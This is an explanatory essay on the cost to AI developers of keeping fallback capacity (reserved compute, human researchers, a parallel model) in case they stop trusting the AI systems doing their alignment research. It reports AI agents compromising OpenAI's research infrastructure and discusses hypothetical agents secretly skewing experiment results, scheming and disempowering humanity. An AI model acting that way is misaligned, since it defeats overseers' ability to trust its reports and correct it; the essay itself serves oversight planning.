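# The cost of keeping a fallback for AI alignment researchers, and the pressure to cut it

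## What is fallback capacity, and why is it a continuing cost?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ alignment researchers, who try to make those systems pursue what their developers intend. Alignment research is part of safety research, which covers any work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capability research makes the systems more powerful. AI systems now do a growing share of all this research. The handoff is the transfer of alignment research, and the judgments it involves, from people to AI systems. Fallback capacity is what would let a developer continue alignment research if it stopped trusting the AI systems doing it. It can be compute (processing power) that the developer can redirect, people who can do the work, or a different AI system.

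OpenAI faced a mild form of the problem on 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that ran its training jobs, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. After early evidence emerged on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had held only about a quarter of the total beforehand.

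That Monday, OpenAI still had other models and engineers who could rebuild the environment. Suppose instead that the fault lay in the model itself, and that the agents running a developer's alignment experiments had been skewing the results for months. Closing a service would not help. The developer would have to work out who could run the next experiment, on which machines, and which of its past results it could still trust. The August figures are encouraging only in that they show compute can move within a week. They don't show that it would move to alignment research, since the chips that Astra gave up went to training and experiments on other models.

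Fallback capacity comes in three forms, which differ greatly in cost. Reserved compute is capacity that a developer can redirect to fallback research at short notice. Until then, it may sit idle or run interruptible work. A human team must be able to design, run and judge alignment experiments without the suspect system, so keeping researchers employed is not enough. A parallel AI system is a second system kept ready to do the research in place of the main one. It helps only if it doesn't share the main system's fault, which is hard to guarantee. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* warns that models used to shape the next generation will pass on their blind spots, so a second system that the first helped to train may not be a safe replacement. None of the three forms is much use alone, since reserved compute, for example, needs people or an AI system to decide what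 to run on it.

### How far the handoff has gone

The broadest measure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). As of August, the company's AI system, Claude, led about 26% of its AI research and development. In February, Claude led under 1%, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale from the research nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. None of the measured work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

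Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. This is a sensible way to assess so many tasks, but a developer that had lost trust in Claude would also have to doubt its own estimate of how much it relied on Claude.

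OpenAI counts finished tasks instead. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are the company's estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and they vary widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to the work. The company's September figures partly support this. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the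 agents produced.

These numbers all cover AI research and development as a whole, and none isolates alignment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one experiment that does. In April 2026, the company gave Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and on a problem with a clear score they did far better than the people a developer would fall back on.

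How much a developer would lose by switching off its AI researchers is harder to estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in research compute. The disagreement matters because a developer that stopped trusting its AI researchers would lose their labour but keep the compute.

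Tadepalli's calculation uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which software progress $P$ depends on research labour $L$ (human or AI) and research compute $C$:

$$P \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

If withdrawing the AI cut effective labour to a quarter and compute stayed the same, progress would fall to about 47% of its former pace. Making up the loss with chips alone would take nearly five and a half times as many. The assumed cut is roughly the reverse of the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in a March poll, a figure the company thinks is somewhat high. The exponents used here describe software progress in general. The drop would be steeper if alignment research depends more on judgment and less on the number of experiments, as seems likely for its harder parts.

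### Why developers hand the work over

Developers mostly justify automating alignment research by arguing that it will otherwise fall behind as AI systems speed up capability research. Greenblatt told Transformer that the companies fear humanity will get "left in the dust". In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the related argument that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Their team therefore set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which Leike, now at Anthropic, regards as a much easier goal than aligning a superhuman system directly. OpenAI still argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but concedes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. The argument for automation depends on developers being in a race, where arriving first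 brings a large advantage, because otherwise a developer could go more slowly.

Joe Carlsmith, who works on Claude's "constitution" at Anthropic, has argued that developers can make the handoff safely, though he is far from sure that they will. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in that researchers can test its claims by experiment or check them by formal methods, and people have a decent record of judging such work. Commercial pressure should also solve many of the problems of evaluation, because companies will want AI that does good science in every field. People don't need to slow the research down, since they can review it as it appears and step in only when they find something wrong. Carlsmith grants that this argument applies much less well to the philosophical side of alignment, where experiments and proofs settle little. The argument is also much weaker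 if the AI is scheming, meaning that it conceals its aims and tampers with the evidence. He also argues that AI capable enough to help would "also be in a position to disempower humanity", so developers need a substantial amount of alignment before they can safely use AI to get more.

Carlsmith's critics point to a gap in human review. A person can usually check a flaw that an AI reports in a piece of research, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Mistakes are easier to catch and correct in capability research, where program speed or revenue shows whether an idea worked and researchers can usually try again after a failure. There is also no agreed point at which trust becomes reasonable, and the alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently. Even if Carlsmith is right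 on every count, his plan needs people who can step in when they find a problem, so it already includes a fallback, whether or not anyone has budgeted for one.

### Safety spending without a fallback

A developer can spend heavily on safety research and still have no fallback. The $18,000 that Anthropic's agents used on the supervision problem was all safety spending, but none of it would leave the company better able to carry on without Claude. If the loss of trust in Claude extended back to April, the company would also have to redo that work.

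A larger safety budget can increase the dependence on AI. According to KSL, Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of its research compute and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. If the second figure describes a subset of the first, the share of safety compute that went to AI-run research was about twice the share for research compute overall. Some fallback capacity also isn't counted as safety spending. An engineer on a capability team who could switch to alignment experiments next week is part of a fallback, and so are chips that serve customers under a contract the developer can interrupt. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, roughly the part that buys machines instead of people's time. This would be a better indicator of fallback capacity than a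 safety budget, since a rising share could give early warning that human research capacity was shrinking.

### The alignment tax and the carrying cost

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with building AI safely instead of by the easiest route. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, did much to spread the term with a 2019 talk that distinguished persuading developers to accept the tax from doing research to reduce it. In 2022 OpenAI applied the term to a drop in GPT-3's scores on some standard language tests, which it had caused by training the model to follow instructions. The researchers reduced the drop by mixing some of the original training objective into the new training.

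That fix was close to a one-off cost. Inventing it was the hard part and happened only once, and any later model could use the result with a little extra compute in training. The more models a developer trains, the less the invention costs per model. Much of the hope for reducing the alignment tax rests on costs of this kind.

A reserve has a carrying cost, which is the yearly cost of keeping it ready. The developer bears this cost whether or not anyone uses the reserve, so ten years without using it cost ten times as much as one. Most of the cost may never appear as a bill. Chips held back from training, or a researcher kept off the main project, have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use the developer could have made of them. Research can lower the carrying cost, for instance by finding useful work that a developer can interrupt without much loss, but the cost still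 recurs every year. A developer that bears it while its rivals don't falls a little further behind them each year, unless a common rule (a limit or minimum that binds every competing developer at once) makes the rivals bear it too.

The same reserve also covers a smaller share of the work as the handoff goes on. Before June 2026, the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was below the total of human working hours. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human one, which left people with about 24% of the combined hours. This is only a rough gauge, because an agent's hour and a person's hour are not worth the same. The human share could have fallen this far even if no researchers had left.

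The loss of skills and habits is less noticeable. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers brought their broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. At Anthropic, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes from two companies, and the people in them may well relearn quickly. But a developer that wants to rely on such people at short notice has to keep them in practice by having them do some work by hand every year that its agents would finish sooner.

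## What would each kind of fallback cost?

No AI developer publishes a price for fallback capacity, so any estimate has to start from what developers pay for chips, researchers and models in general. Much of the best evidence appeared in autumn 2026, when Anthropic had to disclose its accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and an amended version with third-quarter results followed on 2 November.

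Our example is a developer that spends $20 billion a year on compute. It reserves 5% of that, employs 100 researchers who could carry on alignment research without its main AI system, and keeps a parallel AI system ready. The 5% and the 100 are round-number assumptions. The $20 billion is close to real budgets, though on the small side. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent another $9.863 billion in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, as Cape Fear Advisors reported from the new filing in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third-quarter pace at close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute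 in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Reserved compute

Five per cent of $20 billion is $1 billion of compute. Estimates of how much compute the largest developers use indicate roughly how many chips such a reserve would hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) bases its estimates on the developers' disclosures of electrical power, financial filings, analysts' figures and Epoch's own study of data centres. It gives them in H100-equivalents, which express every type of chip as a number of Nvidia's H100 processors.

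| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval | 5% of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 87,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 79,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 60,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 50,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 31,000 |

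A reserve of this size would support serious research. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so 5% of Anthropic's compute would have been enough for at least one. The interval for OpenAI's compute is more than ten times as wide as the reserve would be, so outsiders couldn't tell from estimates like these whether the company was holding one.

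**Idle chips.** The simplest reserve is a set of chips that nobody uses, but leaving them idle doesn't reduce the bill. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum sums that Anthropic must pay its suppliers "regardless of actual usage": $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google, under contracts that run into the 2030s. A week later the Google figure had risen to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Under contracts like these, the developer in the example pays its $1 billion whether or not it uses the chips, so the cost of leaving them idle is the opportunity cost.

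At the moment that is probably more than $1 billion. In the third quarter Anthropic took on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. A company that pays a premium for extra chips presumably expects each one to earn at least the premium price, so it would lose more by leaving a cheaper long-term chip idle than that chip costs. The shortage may well last, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (units of text) the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

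In a slump, by contrast, a reserve could cost Anthropic almost nothing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time while its commitments to suppliers stay fixed. If enough customers left, Anthropic would have spare chips that it had to pay for anyway. But a reserve that existed only because of the slump would disappear as soon as business recovered.

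**Interruptible work.** Reserved chips can instead do something useful until the developer needs them back. The carrying cost is then

$$\text{carrying cost} = R \times (1 - v)$$

where $R$ is the price of the reserve and $v$ is the share of its normal value that the chips still produce while they are on call. If $v$ is 80%, the $1 billion reserve costs $200 million a year, a fifth of what it costs idle. If the chips are worth more than their price, both figures rise together and the ratio between them stays the same.

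The 80% is an assumption, and no developer has published a figure that could replace it. The discount that cloud companies offer on interruptible capacity is a poor measure of what interruptions cost, because it depends partly on how many unsold chips the company has that week. Even if the chips kept only half their value, the reserve would cost $500 million, half as much as leaving them idle.

Research, at least, may lose little. An experiment can save its state at intervals and resume later, and a job that nobody interrupts loses only some priority and convenience. Developers also have plenty of such work. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third served customers. Only a small part of that research would have to tolerate interruption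 to provide a 5% reserve.

The reserve also doesn't have to be a particular set of machines. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Anthropic spent years building software that decides which work runs on which chips, across several clouds and four makes of processor. With software like that, a reserve can be a rule that gives fallback research first call on 5% of whatever is running. This is cheap, but it makes the reserve depend on the scheduling software. If people could reach a reserve only through the job service that OpenAI shut down in July, it would have been unavailable just when they wanted it. The developer would need a separate way to take control of the chips, and none of the published figures include the cost of that.

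The larger danger is that the reserve fills up with work the developer can't easily interrupt. Customers pay well, so the developer will always be tempted to let them use it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of which served customers. That is more than $5 of revenue for each dollar of compute that served them. If the whole $1 billion reserve earned revenue at that average rate, taking it back would cost roughly $100 million a week. The loss might be smaller, because the developer could cut off its least valuable customers first, or larger, because a business that has built its product on an AI model can't easily wait for the model to come back and may not return once it has switched to a competitor.

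SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, is already in a similar position. It rents chips to Anthropic under two agreements that either company can end on 90 days' notice, once initial periods finish in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then reclaim those chips for its own research. But Cape Fear Advisors note that a single customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, and that Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. Few companies would give up a third of their revenue as a precaution, and those that did would still wait three months for the chips. A developer that wants its reserve back within days would do better to fill it with its own experiments, or with batch jobs sold at a lower price on the condition that they may stop without warning.

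**Duplicate research.** The reserved chips could also repeat some of the alignment experiments that the main AI system has already run, this time under human direction or with a different AI. Most of the results would be things the developer already thought it knew, so this would produce only slightly more new findings than leaving the chips idle. But the developer would get an ongoing check on its AI researchers and a fallback team that has recently done the work. If it later found that its agents had been skewing results for months, the duplicates would help it decide which results to keep, which idle chips and interrupted experiments would not.

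Spending the whole reserve on duplication would be wasteful and probably unnecessary. Anthropic's agents used $18,000 on the supervision problem, so repeating a thousand such experiments would cost $18 million, less than 2% of the reserve. The number of people who can design and judge the repetitions limits how many cheap experiments a developer can duplicate. But a developer could afford to duplicate only a few experiments on full-sized models.

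**Buying compute when the need arises.** A developer might prefer to hold no reserve and rent extra chips in an emergency. This costs nothing in a normal year, and Anthropic has shown that a company with enough money can add $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a quarter. However, its compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) also reports the rise in compute's share of revenue. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Across the industry, the hourly price of an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in 2026 by May.

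Getting chips quickly is a bigger problem than paying for them. Even under a short-term contract, they can take months to arrive. Anthropic signed its deals with SpaceX between May and October and expected the last of the capacity in December. Its other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it in AI, and Anthropic warns investors that they may put their own needs first. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres, securing the building and the power early and committing to the chips later. That is a sensible way to keep options open over several years, but it wouldn't help a developer that had to replace its AI researchers this month.

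### Researchers

The example's 100 researchers cost $160 million a year: $1 million each in pay and $600,000 each in AI use.

The figure of $1 million per person is an assumption. In its *company spending breakdown*, Epoch AI could separate staff costs from other spending for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, but not for Anthropic. The figure may be too low for the most sought-after people, since Meta was offering top researchers what Epoch AI called "enormous compensation packages" in late 2025. If pay averaged $3 million, the team would cost $360 million.

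The figure for AI use comes from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That median covers all its researchers, and alignment researchers may use more or less. List prices exceed what the AI costs its developer to run. At Anthropic, the compute that served customers came to less than a fifth of revenue in the first half of the year. But if customers would have bought the same capacity, the list price is a fair measure of what the developer gives up.

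The $600,000 of AI that a researcher uses each year is an odd thing to count as a cost of fallback, because it buys what the fallback is supposed to replace. The money keeps the team productive in ordinary times, which it must be if its members are to understand current research, but they also need regular practice without the main system. Suppose AI multiplies a researcher's output by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March, and each member of the team works without it one day a week. The team then loses three-quarters of a fifth of its output, or 15%, which is worth about $24 million a year if output is valued at what the team costs. Such practice is cheap next to the other items, provided that one day a week is enough to maintain the skill, which nobody has tested.

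These people would also need chips for their experiments. The reserve gives them $10 million of compute each, or $1 billion for a hundred people, which is generous by the standards of smaller companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Without AI agents, a hundred people might struggle to use $1 billion of compute well.

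Greenblatt's formula for research progress, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, gives a rough test of the balance between spending on people and chips. Under a formula of that form, the cheapest way to reach any given pace is to put 55% of spending into labour and 45% into compute. With interruptible compute, the example spends $160 million of the $360 million for people and chips on people, or 44%, which is fairly close. With idle compute, only 14% goes to people, and the developer could buy a better fallback for the same money by holding fewer chips and hiring more researchers. The formula assumes that researchers are available at a steady price, which isn't true of experienced alignment researchers, so it can detect little more than a large imbalance.

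When a problem has a clear score, money buys more progress from agents than from people. If the two researchers in Anthropic's April experiment each earned $1 million a year, a week's pay for both would come to about $38,000. That is more than twice the cost of compute for the agents, which got a much better result.

Retaining the researchers may be harder than paying them. People who go into alignment research generally want their work to affect how AI turns out, and they are unlikely to stay long in a standby job when other companies are hiring. No developer has published turnover figures for a standby team, so it is hard to say how bad the problem would be. The obvious remedy is to give the researchers useful work every week, such as repeating the AI's experiments and checking its results for errors. If the developer would have paid for half of that work anyway, only half of the $160 million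 is a cost of the fallback. But the more useful the team becomes to the main research programme, the more disruptive it is to move the team off that programme for practice.

### A parallel AI system

The example budgets $640 million a year for a parallel AI system. That may be too much or too little, depending on how much of the research behind the system the developer has to pay for again.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, meaning the compute that trains the models a company actually releases, with all spending on research compute. Their estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is 9.6% of about $5 billion. Z.ai's share was 12.3% and MiniMax's was 22.6%, over periods that ended in 2025. The rest went on trying out ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. To price a training run from the number of operations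 it performs, they used

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak chip speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

where speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For the main stage of training they took utilisation to be between 15% and 35%, and the price to be between $1.50 and $3.00. The extremes of those ranges differ more than fourfold in the resulting cost, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of models whose cost is especially uncertain. So the exact percentages are soft. But for all three companies the final run was a small part of the total, and three firms of such different sizes make it unlikely that this is an accident.

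The same shares provide a check on the $640 million allowance. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. A developer that split $20 billion the same way would spend $10 billion on research compute, including $960 million (9.6%) on the year's final training runs. The allowance is two-thirds of that $960 million, so it could plausibly pay for one model a year somewhat below the main system's standard.

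The price of the parallel system does not include any of the other $9 billion. The system is affordable only if it reuses what the developer learned while building the main one, including its training data, code and methods. AI agents have by now produced much of this material, so the second system may well share the main one's faults. Repeating even a tenth of the experiments independently would add about $900 million a year and more than double the price.

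Other companies offer independent models at a much lower price. MiniMax and Z.ai each built their models with total research compute that cost well below $640 million. Some of the saving may come from copying. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Anthropic could hardly treat a model trained this way as independent of Claude. But a developer can choose a model that wasn't copied from its own, and if the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, it can keep a copy for next to nothing. It would then pay to adapt the model to alignment research and test it regularly, and would run it on the reserved compute. Epoch AI judged in May that open-weight models like DeepSeek's were not too far behind the best in quality.

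A developer could also rent a competitor's model. For 100 researchers at OpenAI's rate of use, this would cost $60 million a year at list prices, and the developer would pay only while they were using it. But the competitor could refuse or raise the price, and the developer would be sending some of its most sensitive research through another company's system. Much of the $640 million therefore pays for control and confidentiality, and a developer that could do without them would spend far less.

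A parallel system also goes out of date. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You. If spending on final training runs grows at the same rate, a second system that keeps pace with the main one will cost between $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion next year, which is the same share of the budget as this year. Letting the second system fall behind would save money each year, but the developer would be left with an AI that may be unable to follow the research it is meant to take over.

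If the fallback is one of the developer's own older models, its training is already paid for. Storing the weights is cheap, and Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving those of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It still withdraws old models from service because, it says, the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number. That argument has less force for a fallback, since serving 100 researchers inside the company would take far fewer chips than serving the public. But engineers would have to keep the old model running on new chips and with new research software, and someone would have to check from time to time that it can still do the job. Anthropic has not published what this costs per model. An older model could replace a successor that went wrong in its latest training,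 but if the fault goes back several generations, the older model may have it as well.

### Adding up the example

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute, interruptible | 5% of $20 billion, 80% of value recovered | $200 million | None for the 80%; Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in one quarter (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Researchers' pay | 100 people at $1 million | $100 million | None |
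| Researchers' AI use | $600,000 each | $60 million | $2,400 a day at list prices (OpenAI) |
| Parallel AI system | One model a year, reusing existing research | $640 million | Final runs at 9.6% of research compute (Denain and Wu), or $960 million here |
| **Total** | | **$1 billion** | |
| **Total with idle compute** | Nothing recovered from the reserve | **$1.8 billion** | |

Training the parallel system on the reserved chips would not save the developer money. The $200 million figure is already based on those chips doing $800 million of useful work a year, and the training would displace other work worth just as much. A long training run is also awkward to interrupt, so it would make the reserve harder to reclaim.

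The total of $1 billion is 5% of the developer's spending on compute, and the total rises to 9% if the reserve sits idle. At the $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending by the third quarter, a reserve and a parallel system in the same proportions, still with 100 people, would cost about $1.8 billion, or $3.4 billion with idle compute. Those amounts are 2.7% and 5.1% of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Whether a developer should pay this depends on how likely it is to lose trust in its AI researchers and how much harm would follow.

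The total depends much more on the choice of parallel system than on researchers' pay or the value recovered from interruptible work. Doubling the researchers' pay raises the total to $1.1 billion. If interruptible work recovers only half its value, the total is $1.3 billion. If an open-weight model replaces the parallel system, the fallback costs about $360 million plus the cost of adapting and testing that model. If a second system independently repeats a tenth of the main system's experiments, the fallback costs $1.9 billion.

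## What do AI developers spend on safety today?

The best direct figure for what developers spend on safety comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If between half and two-thirds of the $9.9 billion the company spent on compute in the third quarter went to research, safety work used between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion of compute at an annual rate. A fallback reserve of 5% of all the company's compute would be worth about $2 billion a year, more than safety work used.

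### What the 6% counts

Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate because, according to IT之家, the figure excludes work that improved both safety and capability. It also excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen the models' inputs and outputs.

Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the model became both easier to control and more useful to customers, so that work would not count as safety under Anthropic's rule. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a similarly strict approach for a different purpose. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on capability research, and the limit would fail if companies could avoid it by relabelling projects. They would therefore rather count a harmless project as capability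 research than miss one that speeds up AI progress. A company that wants to look careful may instead be tempted to count anything with a safety benefit as safety research. Anthropic deserves some credit for not doing so, though its strict rule means outsiders can't tell how much useful work the 6% omits.

Anthropic also warns that the percentage is a poor guide to its overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Its April supervision experiment used $18,000 of compute, while the compute used for safety in the July week was worth more than $20 million. Important alignment research might therefore add very little to the total. A single large training run could also lower safety's percentage in a week when the safety teams worked exactly as before.

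Reporters have read a 12% figure in the same disclosure in two ways. EconoTimes took it to be AI-run research's share of all research compute. IT之家, KSL and Park (2026), in the Korean-language *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, took it to be safety's share of the compute used for AI-run research, which is more likely to be right. On that second reading, AI-run research took twice as large a share of safety compute as of research compute overall. Since no share can exceed 100%, AI-run research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. If it used a quarter, half of the safety compute went to work that Claude was running, and a developer that lost trust in Claude would have to re-examine all of that work.

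Outsiders can't yet check any of this. Park writes that Anthropic would have to publish its definitions of the categories, and someone independent would have to take a random sample of the compute and rerun the classifier that sorted it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so it is a sensible thing for the evaluators to start with.

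### Counting publications

Publications provide a longer record than one week of compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from each title alone, the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a piece as safety research if its probability of being about safety was above about one half, and fitted a separate curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety research changed over time.

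OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell, which Finke calls the biggest surprise in the data. Its product teams may have begun to publish more, or the count may have missed some of its safety research. A reader of Finke's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment blog, and Finke replied that a second version would have to include them. The count includes only about 17 Anthropic posts a year, so reclassifying one changes that year's share by about six percentage points.

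The main problem, which a better list of posts would not solve, is that companies publish much of their safety research and keep most of their advances in capability research secret. Another reader raised this objection and added that DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke's own main reservation is that a short post counts as much as a long project. The count is also hard to use for judging a fallback, because a paper whose authors relied on Claude throughout looks much like one whose authors could have managed without it.

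### Other developers, and the people doing the work

Until September 2026, according to Park, outsiders could not check how much frontier developers put into safety research. OpenAI had promised alignment 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023, but the pledge did not show how much it actually used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates total compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but these totals combine research with serving users.

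Even if all these companies published a safety percentage, readers would need to know what it was a percentage of. Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business instead of frontier research. Counting the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to roughly a quarter. A developer could make its safety share look larger or smaller by choosing a different total, without changing how it uses its chips.

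Staff numbers would be more useful for judging a fallback, but they are hard to find in company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving its models. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, with no separate line for safety. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR see staffing data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to hide research methods, but a much weaker one for hiding how many people could do alignment experiments without Claude, since a rival would learn little from the number.

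Anthropic has reported that its monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a further check, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to people, according to IT之家. A few employees could read 50 records a week. If Anthropic stopped trusting the systems that choose those 50, its staff would have 2,000 times as many to review.

### Is there a reserve in any of these figures?

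None of the figures above is identified as a reserve. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, but only as examples of how a developer might allocate compute.

The 6% provides part of a fallback, because a developer that stopped trusting its AI researchers would keep the chips. It could use the chips that had been running the agents' alignment experiments to run experiments designed by people instead. Research at roughly the present scale might therefore need no extra compute at first, only people able to use the existing chips. Extra chips would matter more if the developer had to repeat months of suspect work while keeping new research going, or if it wanted to make up for the lost AI labour with more experiments.

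A developer can't count on its idle chips as a reserve, though they can be mistaken for one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute, and give a made-up example in which 7% is idle, 64% goes to capability research and 4% to other research. The idle 7% is larger than the 5% reserve in the earlier cost example, but Dean and Larsen's category covers spare machines for replacing broken ones, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in use. If the spares were used for something else, the next hardware failure might halt a training run. Chips that are down may need repair first, and the new racks will probably have other work as soon as they are ready. Some of this capacity might help in an emergency, but the 7% could be made up of different machines every week.

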